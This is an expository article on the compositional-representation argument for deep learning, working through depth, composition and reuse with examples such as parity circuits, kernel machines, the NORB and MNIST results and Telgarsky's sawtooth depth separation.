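# The compositional-representation argument for deep learning: compact representations, reuse and generalisation

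## What the argument claims, and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks of many layers. Such a network usually handles inputs that were not in its training data, such as new photographs, and researchers still disagree about why this works so well. The compositional-representation argument is one common answer. According to this argument, a deep network builds complicated concepts out of simpler ones and reuses the simpler ones many times. This keeps the function it computes compact, so the network needs fewer examples to learn it. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun gave the argument its modern form from 2007 onwards.

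### Units, layers and features

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces another list as output, such as one score for each object that the photograph might show. The smallest piece of the formula is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The diagrams in *Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) use a function that leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With this function, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 turns the inputs 3 and 5 into 6 − 5 + 0.5 = 1.5. It turns the inputs 1 and 5 into zero, because their total is −2.5.

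Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. The layers before the output layer are called hidden layers, and a shallow network has only one. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of successive layers of nonlinear computation between input and output. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer cannot, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Authors count depth differently. Delalleau and Bengio, in *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks* (2011), include the output layer, so for them a shallow network has depth two.

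The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A layer of 100 units that reads 20 inputs has 2,100 of them, and a second layer of 100 units adds 10,100 more. Training sets the parameters using examples, which are inputs paired with the right answers. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats this with the next example, often millions of times.

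Generalisation is accuracy on inputs that were not in the training data. Success on the training examples does not guarantee it. For example, a table that stores every training photograph with its label can label all of those photographs correctly but cannot label a new one.

The values that a hidden layer computes form an intermediate representation, which later layers use as their only input. A feature is a property of the input that these values encode. *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009) gives examples such as a sentence being in the past tense or an object in a video moving at two metres per second. Its main illustration is a detector for the category "man" in photographs. Pixels alone are a poor guide to whether a man is present, since two pictures of men can differ in nearly every pixel. The hope is that early layers encode edges, later ones encode local shapes and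 then parts of objects, and the last layers can identify the category from the parts. Nobody programs these features by hand. A single unit can encode a feature, or many units can encode it together.

### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a function has 20 inputs and each can take ten values. A table of the function then has 10^20 cells, one for each combination of input values. If the function has no regularity, each cell may hold a different output, so examples of some cells give a learner no information about the rest. A billion examples cover at most one cell in every hundred billion. Each additional input makes the table ten times larger, and a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs.

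This exponential growth with the number of inputs is the curse of dimensionality. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe two forms of it. The first affects the number of parameters a network needs to represent the function. The second affects training, where the number of examples needed grows rapidly and progress slows.

Real functions are seldom as irregular as a random table, and the usual first assumption is that they are smooth. Nearby inputs then give similar outputs, so one example carries information about its neighbours. Smoothness alone may not be enough when there are many inputs. Poggio and colleagues consider functions of n inputs whose derivatives exist and stay bounded up to order m, where a larger m means a smoother function. They show that a shallow network needs on the order of (1/ε)^(n/m) units to approximate an arbitrary function of this kind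 to within an error ε, and that no reasonable method does better. With 20 inputs, an error of 0.1 and m = 1, that is 10^20 again, ignoring constant factors. With m = 2 it drops to 10^10, but doubling the inputs to 40 brings it back to 10^20. Bengio, Courville and Vincent describe the same problem in *Representation Learning* (2012). A learner that relies on smoothness alone needs examples of each rise and fall, or wrinkle, in the function, and the number of wrinkles may grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors.

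Another kind of structure, composition, helps far more. Suppose the 20-input function is a tree of small functions, each of which takes two values and passes one result up to the next, until a single value remains. Such a tree has 19 small functions. If every intermediate value is also one of ten, each small function is a table of 100 entries, and 1,900 entries describe the whole function. The reduction from 10^20 is so large that it is natural to suspect something similar is behind the success of deep networks.

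### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument makes four claims:

1. The tasks of interest consist of simpler sub-tasks.
2. A deep network can represent such a task with few units, because it computes an intermediate result once and uses it often.
3. A function with fewer parts to determine needs fewer training examples.
4. Training finds such a representation.

The conclusion is that deep networks generalise because of reuse.

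Step 1 is a claim about the world. The other steps correspond to three areas that Danhofer and colleagues distinguish within the theory of deep learning. Step 2 concerns approximation (what a network can represent), step 3 concerns generalisation, and step 4 concerns optimisation (what training finds). Each step can fail while the others hold.

Step 1 fails for a function that assigns an independent random value to each of the 10^20 cells. Such a function has no sub-tasks, and no description of it is much shorter than the full table.

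Step 2 can fail even when a task clearly has parts, because whether depth helps also depends on what the parts do. For example, one can sum 20 numbers by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on through five levels. But a single unit already computes a weighted sum of all its inputs, so using five levels gives no advantage.

The simplest motivation for step 3 comes from counting. Forty yes-or-no settings allow 2^40 different functions, and a well-chosen example with a yes-or-no answer can rule out half of those that remain, so about forty examples could single out the right one, whereas a table of a million independent yes-or-no entries needs a million examples. Reuse also reduces the number of examples needed. Bengio observes that edge detectors and detectors of object parts serve many visual categories at once, so examples from every category help the network learn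 them, and he says the gain is proportional to the number of tasks that share a feature. For example, pictures of bicycles can improve the wheel detector that a network also needs for cars.

The argument's weak point is the link between the number of parameters and the number of examples needed. *Representation Learning* cautiously says that if a deep network represents the same functions with fewer parameters, "learning theory would suggest" that fewer examples suffice. It adds that the relevant quantity is strictly the VC-dimension, a measure of how many different labellings of a set of inputs a class of functions can produce. This is a property of the whole class of functions from which the learner chooses, so a compact target function does not by itself reduce the number of examples needed if the network is large enough to compute a vast number of other functions that fit the same examples.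 A plain count of parameters also cannot explain Bengio's observation, in a footnote to *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012), that deep networks in his group's experiments tended to generalise very well even with quite large numbers of parameters.

Step 4 is a separate matter, as theorists have said from early on. Delalleau and Bengio prove that certain functions have efficient deep representations, but add that, in general, nothing guarantees that standard training will easily converge to them. Fourteen years later, Danhofer and colleagues make the same distinction between representing a function compactly and learning it from examples. The tree of 19 tables is hard to learn because ordinary examples contain only the 20 inputs and the final output, from which the learner has to work out both the wiring and the contents of the tables. If the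 training data included the intermediate values, the 1,900 entries would be easy to fill in.

### Depth, composition and reuse

The conclusion is specifically about reuse, but much of the evidence people cite for it concerns something else. Two small calculations show the difference, using addition and multiplication in place of neural units because the operations are easy to count.

Computing x^16 by repeatedly multiplying by x takes 15 multiplications, but squaring takes only four, giving x^2, x^4, x^8 and x^16. Each squaring uses the previous result twice. This is reuse in the strict sense, where one intermediate result enters several places in the later computation. Shpilka and Yehudayoff (2010), in *Arithmetic Circuits*, a survey of how many operations polynomials require, give the general version, in which n squarings produce x^(2^n). They call a circuit a formula if it has the shape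 of a tree, which means that each intermediate result is used only once, whereas circuits in general can use a result several times.

No formula can compute x^16 with fewer than 15 operations. Addition never raises the degree of a polynomial above that of its parts, and multiplication only adds two degrees together, so a tree needs at least 16 separate copies of x to reach degree 16, and joining them takes at least 15 operations. Multiplying the copies in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, takes four levels. Repeated squaring has the same depth, so its saving from 15 operations to four is due to reuse alone.

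The second calculation, the product (a1+b1)(a2+b2)...(a20+b20), takes 20 additions and 19 multiplications. Expanding it means choosing either the a or the b from each bracket, which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 terms of 20 factors each. A shallow network whose hidden units multiply and whose output unit adds would need a hidden unit for every term. Computing in layers replaces about a million terms with 39 operations. The calculation uses composition, which means feeding one function's output into another, but it involves no reuse, because each sum and each partial product enters only one later step.

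A deep network that has found the factored form has no result that several later units use, so anyone who inspected it for reuse would find none. Factoring can reasonably be called a kind of sharing too, but only in comparison with the expansion, a longer computation that nobody carries out. In the expansion, a1 appears in 524,288 different terms, and the bracket deals with all of them in one addition.

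Much of the literature does not distinguish between depth, composition and reuse. *Representation Learning* places reuse "at the heart of the theoretical advantages behind deep learning". It explains this by the paths from input to output, which it describes as ways to reuse different parts and whose number can grow exponentially with depth. This description fits x^16. Each squaring uses the previous result twice, so 2^4 = 16 paths run from x to the output through only four operations. The description does not fit the product of sums, where each of the forty inputs has only one path to the output, yet the saving is much larger than for x^16.

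Some of the theorems behind the general claim are also strong results about depth and composition that don't support the claim about reuse. Delalleau and Bengio prove exponential savings for two families of polynomials. In one family, each result feeds several units in the next layer. The other is a tree, like the product of sums, so each result feeds only one unit and is not reused. The main theorem of Poggio and colleagues, at least in its basic form, is also about trees, and they attribute the exponential advantage to locality, meaning that each small function depends on only a few variables. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) calls depth "a proxy for hierarchical composition" and illustrates it with a product of eight variables, multiplied in pairs and then in pairs of pairs. Each of the six partial products in that example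 feeds a single later multiplication.

"Reuse" can also mean weight sharing, which is easy to confuse with reuse in the strict sense. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This reuses a procedure on different inputs, whereas squaring reuses a value. Poggio and colleagues state that their exponential advantage does not need weight sharing. But weight sharing reduces the number of parameters to learn, so it may still matter a good deal for step 3.

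A result on polynomials partly answers how much reuse in the strict sense can save. Shpilka and Yehudayoff report that if a family of polynomials has circuits whose size and degree both grow no faster than some fixed power of n, then it also has formulas whose size grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. Giving up all reuse therefore increases size by much less than an exponential factor, so in this setting an exponential saving at moderate degree has to come mainly from composition. For n = 1,000, n^(log n) with the logarithm to base two is around 10^30, while 2^n is roughly 10^301. The power x^(2^n) escapes this limit only because its degree is exponential. Reuse still matters, since a factor of 10^30 would be impractical, and the result concerns exact polynomials, not neural networks that approximate.

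## The early case for deep architectures, 2007 to 2015

When Bengio and LeCun began to argue for depth, most machine learning researchers were using other methods. In *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall that the field had largely given up on neural networks by the late 1990s. Many researchers expected gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce the error, to get stuck at poor solutions that no small change could improve. Experience seemed to confirm this. Bengio's 2009 monograph reports that networks with one or two hidden layers trained well enough, but deeper ones usually gave worse results, even though a deeper network can easily represent whatever a shallower one can. Convolutional networks were the exception, training well with five to seven layers, though nobody was sure why.

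The main alternative was the kernel machine, of which the support vector machine is the best-known kind. It stores training examples x1, ..., xn and compares each new input x with all of them:

f(x) = b + α1 K(x, x1) + ... + αn K(x, xn)

The kernel K measures similarity. The widely used Gaussian kernel, K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²), equals 1 for identical inputs and is close to zero when their distance is much larger than the width σ. Training adjusts only b and the coefficients α, which is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, a chapter in a book on kernel machines, Bengio and LeCun (2007) argued that these methods were "little more than souped-up template matchers".

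In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto found a way to train deeper networks. They trained one layer at a time, without labels, to model the output of the layer below, and then adjusted the whole network using labelled examples. This pre-training later proved less important than it first seemed. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, explains that well-chosen initial weights, along with units that replace negative totals with zero, made it possible to train deep networks directly. By 2015, LeCun and colleagues considered pre-training necessary only for small data sets. But in 2007 it made deep networks practical, and the open question was why they would be useful.

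### Parity with 32 bits

The chapter's best-known example is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. An XOR gate answers it for two bits by outputting 1 if exactly one of them is 1. For 32 bits, a five-layer tree of 31 XOR gates can do it. The first layer uses 16 gates to handle the bits in pairs, and layers of eight, four, two and one combine the results.

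Now suppose the circuit has only two layers, a layer of AND gates followed by a single OR gate. Each AND gate checks a list of conditions, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 2 is off", and the OR gate outputs 1 if any list is satisfied. Circuits of this kind can compute any yes-or-no function, but parity is a worst case. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so an AND gate that ignored even one bit would accept some inputs of the wrong parity. Each gate therefore has to check all 32 bits, so it accepts exactly one input. Half of the 2^32 possible inputs have an odd number of ones, so the circuit needs 2^31 = 2,147,483,648 AND gates. Bengio and LeCun compare such circuits to lookup tables, and note that in 2006 the largest table that would fit on one memory chip had about 32 input bits.

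A neural unit can do more than an AND gate, however, and the chapter itself describes a two-layer circuit of threshold units that handles the example with only 32 hidden units. A threshold unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit adds up the input bits. The first outputs 1 if the total is at least 1, the second if it is at least 2, and so on, so an input with k ones switches on the first k units. The output unit gives these units the weights −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. Each weight is larger in magnitude than the sum of those before it, so the last active unit determines the sign of the weighted sum. One active unit gives −2, two give 2, three give −6 and four give 10. The weighted sum is negative exactly when the number of ones is odd.

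This circuit has 33 units instead of two billion gates. Its drawback, according to the chapter, is that the weights grow exponentially, and for 32 bits the largest is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. This growth can be avoided if the output weights alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1, because the total is then 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number.

A shallow neural network can compute 32-bit parity with 33 units and small weights. The deep tree needs more units, 93 in total, because each of its 31 XOR gates takes three threshold units. It has fewer parameters, 279 against 1,089, because each unit has only two inputs. That saving is useful but far smaller than the factor of millions suggested by the AND-OR comparison. The example shows that two layers of AND and OR gates are a very bad way to compute parity, but it gives no reason to think the same of a shallow neural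 network.

Parity is also mostly an example of composition, and reuse plays a smaller part. One can build XOR from simpler gates as "a and not b, or b and not a", which uses each input twice. The tree then has 93 AND and OR gates, ignoring negations. If each intermediate result could be used only once, the circuit would have to recompute many of them and would need 1,023 gates, which is eleven times as many but still far fewer than two billion.

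Reuse is more prominent in another of the chapter's examples, the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. Computing the transform of 1,024 values directly takes 1,024² = 1,048,576 multiplications. The fast method works in ten steps, and each intermediate value contributes to two values in the next step. It takes only 5,120 multiplications, about 205 times fewer. This ratio grows with the length of the signal, but much more slowly than exponentially.

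Early advocates of deep architectures usually illustrated reuse with a computer program. In slides for a talk, Bengio (2013) contrasted a main program whose subroutines call shared smaller ones with a program that repeats the smaller ones' code wherever it is needed. The comparison shows how reuse avoids repetition, but a program can also call one subroutine many times with different inputs, which corresponds to weight sharing in a convolutional network. A unit in a fully connected network computes only one value for each input to the network, though later units can share that value.

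### Learning by similarity to stored examples

The chapter's other main argument is that a Gaussian kernel machine generalises only near its stored examples because it relies on smoothness, so it needs examples of each rise and fall in the function.

Bengio and LeCun make this precise with a theorem by Michael Schmitt. Along a straight line, a weighted sum of k Gaussians of equal width, plus a constant, can cross zero at most 2k times. If a line crosses the boundary between two classes 19 times, a kernel machine therefore needs at least ten Gaussians to reproduce that boundary, even if the boundary is a regular wave that a short formula could describe. However, they note that if most of the data lie far from the boundary, a much simpler boundary may classify them nearly as well, and in their example two Gaussians might be enough.

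The result for parity is much stronger. A Gaussian kernel machine with centres on the possible inputs needs at least 2^(d−1) non-zero coefficients to compute the parity of d bits. The centres are training examples, so for 32 bits it needs at least 2^31 examples, which is half of all possible inputs, and can generalise to at most the other half. It needs so many because it relies on similarity between inputs, and parity makes similarity as unhelpful as possible. The nearest neighbours of any input, which differ from it in one bit, all have the opposite parity.

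The chapter adds that d + 1 Gaussians are enough if their centres can be anywhere. For 32 bits that is 33 Gaussians, the same as the number of units in the threshold circuit. A machine with 33 freely placed Gaussians is still shallow, so the exponential number of Gaussians comes from using stored examples as templates rather than from a lack of depth.

The same is true of the chapter's example from vision. Suppose a white image of a million pixels contains two motifs, each of 25 pixels and each in any of D positions. A kernel machine needs a template of the full image for every combination of positions, which takes about 1,000,000 × D² operations. A network with small local detectors needs 2 × 25 × D. For D = 1,000, that is a trillion operations against 50,000. The difference comes from handling the two parts separately, as the compositional argument predicts, but the network with local detectors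 has only one hidden layer. The authors acknowledge this, and attribute the limits of kernel machines to their local response as well as their shallowness.

This seems to matter a good deal for real images, because pixels change quickly as objects move. If a letter W slides sideways, a pixel in its lower half turns from white to black and back four times. A U can share more pixels with an O in the same place than with another U a few pixels away. LeCun and colleagues give a similar example with dogs. Two photographs of Samoyeds, a white wolf-like breed, may differ in almost every pixel if the poses and backgrounds differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may look nearly identical. A good representation has to ignore large irrelevant differences while responding to small relevant ones. The 2007 chapter itself cites theorems by which shallow networks can approximate any function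 if they are large enough, so the review goes too far when it concludes that a shallow classifier working on raw pixels "could not possibly" tell the two animals apart while grouping the Samoyeds together. The issue is how many units and examples shallow networks need.

A learner that does better than a kernel machine has to assume something other than smoothness. Bengio and LeCun give the example of a learner that prefers functions with short programs. It could learn parity from a small number of examples, because parity takes only a few lines of code. They propose instead to prefer functions that consist of several levels of simpler functions, and depth is a way to express that preference. Parity is a poor example of the benefits of depth in practice, since gradient descent has great trouble learning it in deep networks too. In 2009 Bengio also stated a limit of the argument, which is that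 no algorithm will do much better than one that relies on nearby examples if the rises and falls of a function have no underlying regularity.

### Distributed representations and shared features

A local representation has a separate unit for each item, so it needs 1,024 units to represent 1,024 items, with exactly one unit on at a time. A distributed representation describes each item by a combination of features, so ten on-off units can represent all 1,024. Bengio's monograph makes the same comparison for input space. Three clusters divide a plane into three regions, but three straight lines can divide it into seven, because each region is identified by which side of each line it lies on. With enough input variables, 30 such two-way splits can distinguish about a billion regions.

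*Representation Learning* attributes the advantage to reuse. In a clustering method or a decision tree, each region of the input space has its own parameters, so examples from one region don't help in another. In a distributed representation, a feature's parameters apply to many inputs that are not near each other. For example, a network might learn to detect hats from pictures of adults and glasses from pictures of children, and then correctly describe a child in a hat.

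This explains well how a learner could generalise far from its examples, but the number of regions makes the representation look more powerful than it is. A single output unit that takes 30 features as input has only 31 parameters, so it cannot assign an independent label to each of a billion regions. The representation helps only if the answer depends on the features in some simple way.

Distributed representations also don't require depth, since one hidden layer can produce them. *Representation Learning* lists ten general assumptions about the world, and different ones support the two ideas. The assumption that several factors combine to produce the data supports distributed representations, while the assumption that abstract concepts are defined in terms of less abstract ones supports depth. Either assumption can hold without the other. Bengio notes in his monograph that a forest of decision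 trees also forms a distributed representation, because the leaves that an input reaches in the different trees jointly describe it.

Sharing features across tasks is closer to reuse in the strict sense, as when the same wheel detector helps to recognise both bicycles and cars. In the monograph, this sharing extends to every level, with high-level features built from a common pool of lower-level ones. Bengio expected this to help even with categories absent from training, because they might correspond to new combinations of familiar features. Bengio and LeCun had already hoped that a system trained on many tasks could learn another from only a few labelled examples.

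*Representation Learning* reports that feature-learning methods won both transfer learning contests held in 2011, which tested whether features learned on some tasks helped with others. The winners of the first contest used layer-by-layer pre-training. A variant of sparse coding, which learns a single layer of features, won the second. The results are therefore better evidence for learning and sharing features than for using many layers.

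### The visual cortex and human learning

Early proponents of deep architectures often pointed to the brain. According to Bengio's monograph, the visual system alone has roughly five to ten levels, which detect edges, then simple shapes, then more complex ones. The brain also appears to use distributed representations, with around 1 to 4 per cent of neurons active at a time. This makes it plausible that a layered system can see well, but it doesn't establish that layers are necessary, or that the brain generalises well because it reuses intermediate results. Many other features of the brain could explain why it generalises well.

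Bengio and LeCun also appeal to how people learn. They argue that people could learn concepts in any order if concepts did not form a hierarchy, whereas children learn simple concepts first and express later ones in terms of them. This order of learning is reasonable evidence that some concepts depend on others, but much weaker evidence about how many layers a network needs to recognise an object in a photograph, which people do instantly, without going through definitions.

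A third biological argument concerns the optic nerve. If every way of connecting its millions of fibres to the brain were equally likely, the genome could not hold enough information to specify the right one. But a wiring that keeps neighbouring fibres together works well, and simple chemical gradients can produce it. The authors suggest that this is no coincidence, because the brain developed in the same physical world it has to model. They therefore "hope" that a few simple assumptions will cover most of what an intelligent system has to learn. Much of the early case that real tasks have reusable parts rests on this kind of reasoning.

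### Kernel machines against convolutional networks

The chapter also reports experiments on two sets of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. NORB contains photographs of 50 toys in five categories: animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. Half of the toys appear only in the test set, so a system has to recognise objects that were not in its training images. Each toy is photographed from 162 viewpoints under six kinds of lighting. The easier version has plain backgrounds and 24,300 stereo pairs of images for training. The harder version has 291,600 pairs, with cluttered backgrounds, shifted and rotated toys, and a sixth category for images without an object.

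These are the percentages of test images that each method got wrong:

| Method | MNIST | MNIST with added distorted training images | NORB, plain | NORB, cluttered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian kernel machine | 1.40 | 0.67 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.60 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Convolutional network | 0.70 | 0.49 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Kernel machine on features from the convolutional network | – | – | 5.9 | 5.9 |

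The difference was largest on the cluttered NORB images, where the kernel machine made six times as many errors as the convolutional network. The kernel machine also took almost twice as long to train and about 50 times as long to classify an image. The argument about templates predicts this gap in errors. Most pixels in these images belong to the background, so comparing whole images mainly measures how similar the backgrounds are.

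The last row of the table is perhaps the most informative. A kernel machine given the convolutional network's features instead of raw pixels had an error rate of 5.9 per cent, lower than either method alone. The same kind of classifier had an error rate of 43.3 per cent on raw pixels, so the improvement clearly came from the learned features.

It is harder to say whether depth made those features good. The convolutional network had more layers than the kernel machine, but it also had local connections, the same weights at every position, and pooling, which makes a feature less sensitive to its exact location. The NORB experiments included neither a convolutional network with a single hidden layer nor a deep network without convolutions, so they cannot separate the effect of depth from the effects of the other differences.

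The MNIST results support the argument a little. Among networks without built-in knowledge of images, adding a second hidden layer only reduced the error rate from 1.60 to 1.53 per cent. A deep network with Hinton's pre-training reached 0.95 per cent, so depth helped, but only with the right training. However, adding distorted copies of the training digits, to teach the network which changes to ignore, reduced the error rate with one hidden layer from 1.60 to 0.70 per cent. The extra examples helped as much as the convolutional design, which also reached 0.70 per cent without them.

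### From some functions to most functions

The boldest claim in the 2007 chapter is that *most* functions with a compact deep representation have no compact shallow one. If this were true, anyone who believed that vision has a compact deep solution could conclude that it probably needs depth, without studying vision itself.

Bengio and LeCun give three reasons to prefer deep architectures, but none of them is enough to make the case. They cite a theorem by Johan Håstad that, at every depth, there are functions a small circuit can compute but that require an exponentially large circuit with one layer fewer. The theorem shows only that such functions exist, and they could still be rare.

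They also count formulas. With 32 inputs there are 3^32 possible AND terms, because each input can appear, appear negated or be absent, and only a tiny fraction of all yes-or-no functions have a formula with few terms. That is correct, but the fraction with small deep circuits is also tiny. Each gate in a circuit of 1,000 two-input gates takes about 24 bits to specify, so there are at most around 2^24,000 such circuits, compared with 2^4,294,967,296 functions of 32 bits. By the chapter's formula, there are about 2^42,000 two-layer formulas with 1,000 terms. These formulas far outnumber the circuits, so one cannot show by counting that the functions with compact deep circuits lack compact shallow formulas.

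The remaining reason is that multiplying out a circuit with many alternating layers of AND and OR gates tends to produce an exponential number of terms. This is probably the intuition behind the claim, and it is reasonable for this way of flattening a circuit, but another way may produce a far smaller circuit. For example, the parity tree expands into two billion terms, but 33 threshold units in two layers compute the same function.

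The claim may still be true for some natural way of picking deep circuits at random, though the chapter doesn't specify one. Even then, the tasks people care about, such as recognising a face or understanding a sentence, are not picked at random, so the argument still requires evidence that these tasks benefit from depth.

The chapter concedes that not all functions decompose into levels of simpler ones, and its conclusion refers to "many" functions instead of "most". In 2009 Bengio was more careful, writing that the circuit theorems "do not prove" that the functions needed for AI require deep architectures. He added that there might be no universally right depth, since each task may have its own minimum. He defined a compact representation as one with few adjustable elements, and said only that he "would expect" it to generalise better from a given number of examples.

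By 2015 the success of deep networks had made the theoretical case seem less urgent. LeCun and colleagues present the progression from edges to objects, earlier only a hope, as what image networks typically learn, and they rely mainly on record results in image and speech recognition. Those results are strong evidence that deep networks work, but they do not show whether reuse is the reason. The same three researchers return to the question in their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021). They write that deep networks often generalise better than shallow ones with the same number of parameters, and say they believe this is because each layer combines the features of the one before in many different ways.

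## How much smaller a deep network can be than a shallow one

Step 2 of the argument is the mathematical claim that a deep network can represent some functions with far fewer units than a shallow one. Theorists have proved many versions of this claim, called depth separations. In each, a small deep network can compute a particular function, but any shallower network must be very large to do the same. The conditions matter because a theorem may hold only for certain kinds of unit, for enormous inputs, or when the shallow network has to match the function exactly.

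### Circuits of logic gates

The oldest results concern circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in which a gate may take any number of inputs. In *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, Håstad (1986) proved the result that Bengio and LeCun cited, that removing a single layer can make the required size exponential. He also proved nearly exact bounds for parity, which show that a circuit of depth k needs roughly 2 to the power n^(1/(k−1)) gates to compute the parity of n bits. For 1,024 bits, ignoring constant factors, the exponent is 1,024 at depth two, 32 at depth three and about ten at depth four.

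His proof fixes most inputs at random. After that, one can usually rewrite an AND of small ORs as an OR of small ANDs. The swap puts two layers of the same kind next to each other, so they merge and the circuit loses a layer. Repeating these steps reduces a small circuit to one too simple to compute the parity of the remaining bits.

These gates are much weaker than neural units, as the 33-unit network for parity shows. Håstad and Goldmann (1991), in *On the Power of Small-Depth Threshold Circuits*, came closer to neural networks by allowing threshold gates. Their function is a tree with k alternating levels of AND and OR gates and N^(2k−2) inputs. They proved that a threshold circuit of depth k − 1 needs at least 2^(cN) gates to compute it, for some positive constant c and large enough N. However, the theorem covers only monotone circuits, in which all weights are positive and no input is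 negated. If negative weights are allowed, a depth-three circuit can compute the function for every k, and its size grows more slowly than an exponential of any fixed power of the number of inputs. Neural networks use negative weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. For depth-three circuits with negation, they proved exponential bounds only when the gates count their inputs without weights and each gate in either the first or the middle layer reads few inputs.

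The general case is very hard. Safran's *Every Layer Counts* (2026) reports that the only known exponential separation for threshold circuits is between depths two and three, and that it assumes a limit on the size of the weights at depth two.

This affects what anyone can prove about neural networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Most of the theorems below concern the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. For any integer z, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so two ReLUs can replace a threshold gate. As Krishnan and Mossel (2026) point out in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, a strong depth separation for ReLU networks with yes-or-no outputs would therefore solve an open problem about threshold circuits. Most progress has been on functions of real numbers, where this obstacle is weaker.

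### The sawtooth

The standard example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It has a single input x between 0 and 1, and it starts from the tent map, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and then falls back to 0. Two ReLUs are enough to compute it:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

The second unit is off up to x = 1/2, so the result is 2x. Beyond that point, the result is 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. Telgarsky's version has a third unit that makes the map zero outside the interval.

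Applying the tent map T twice gives two tents, or four straight pieces. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls from 1 to 0, so T(T(x)) traces the tent again in reverse. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so k applications give 2^k. Each layer's units can include the previous tent map's weighted sum in their own weights, so a network needs only k hidden layers of two units each, or 2k units in total, to compute all k applications.

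A network with one hidden layer adds up the outputs of its units. Each unit switches on or off at one point along the line, so the sum of m units has at most m bends and m + 1 straight pieces. For k = 20, the deep network produces 1,048,576 pieces with 40 units, while a shallow network needs at least 1,048,575 units to match it.

Intermediate depths are worth checking too. A layer of 2^j units can do the work of j tent maps, which gives these sizes for the same function:

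| Hidden layers | Tent maps per layer | Units per layer | Total units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

Adding a second hidden layer removes 99.8 per cent of the units, while going from ten layers to twenty saves none. The two-layer network is also close to the smallest possible for its depth. Telgarsky shows that adding functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers. A network with l layers of m units each therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces, so two layers of equal width need at least 512 units each.

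Telgarsky also shows that a shallow network with far fewer pieces than the sawtooth cannot approximate it closely. He takes 2^k evenly spaced points, labelled alternately 0 and 1, and counts a network's output as 1 if it is at least 1/2 and as 0 otherwise. The deep network labels every point correctly. A function with t pieces can cross the level 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, so it gives runs of neighbouring points the same label although their true labels alternate. It therefore mislabels at least a fraction (2^k − 4t)/(3 × 2^k) of the points. For k = 20, a shallow network with 100,000 units mislabels at least 20 per cent of them.

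The reduction in size depends on applying the same operation to its own output. A tent map folds the interval in half, so whatever the later layers compute appears twice, once on each side of the fold. Each new layer uses two units and doubles the number of linear pieces, whereas each new unit in a shallow network adds one.

The sawtooth network also reuses values in the strict sense, since both units in a layer take the previous tent map's value as input. If each unit could pass its output to only one later unit, the same construction would need 2 + 4 + ... + 2^20 = 2,097,150 units, more than the shallow network. The sawtooth is therefore a better example of reuse than the product of sums. It also allows weight sharing, because every layer after the first can have the same weights. Telgarsky notes that a recurrent network, which applies one small block repeatedly, computes the sawtooth with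 the same number of parameters for every k.

His 2016 follow-up covers many other kinds of unit. According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), the deep network has on the order of k³ units, while networks with at most k layers need exponentially many.

### Linear regions in possible and typical networks

With several inputs, a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function on each. Montúfar and colleagues extended the counting argument to this case in 2014. According to *From Deep to Shallow* (An, Boussaid and colleagues, 2017), they showed that deep networks can have many more linear regions than shallow ones with the same number of hidden units.

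The sawtooth gives a simple example with two inputs. A shallow network with 40 units defines 40 lines in the plane, which divide it into at most 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 regions. A network with the same number of units in ten layers of four can apply a tent map to each input in every layer. This divides each side of the unit square into 2^10 pieces, and so the square into 2^20 = 1,048,576 regions.

A network can reach these numbers with carefully chosen weights, but with most weights it doesn't. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that at the start of training, when the weights are random, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, even when the units are arranged in more layers. The number also stayed far below the maximum in the networks they trained.

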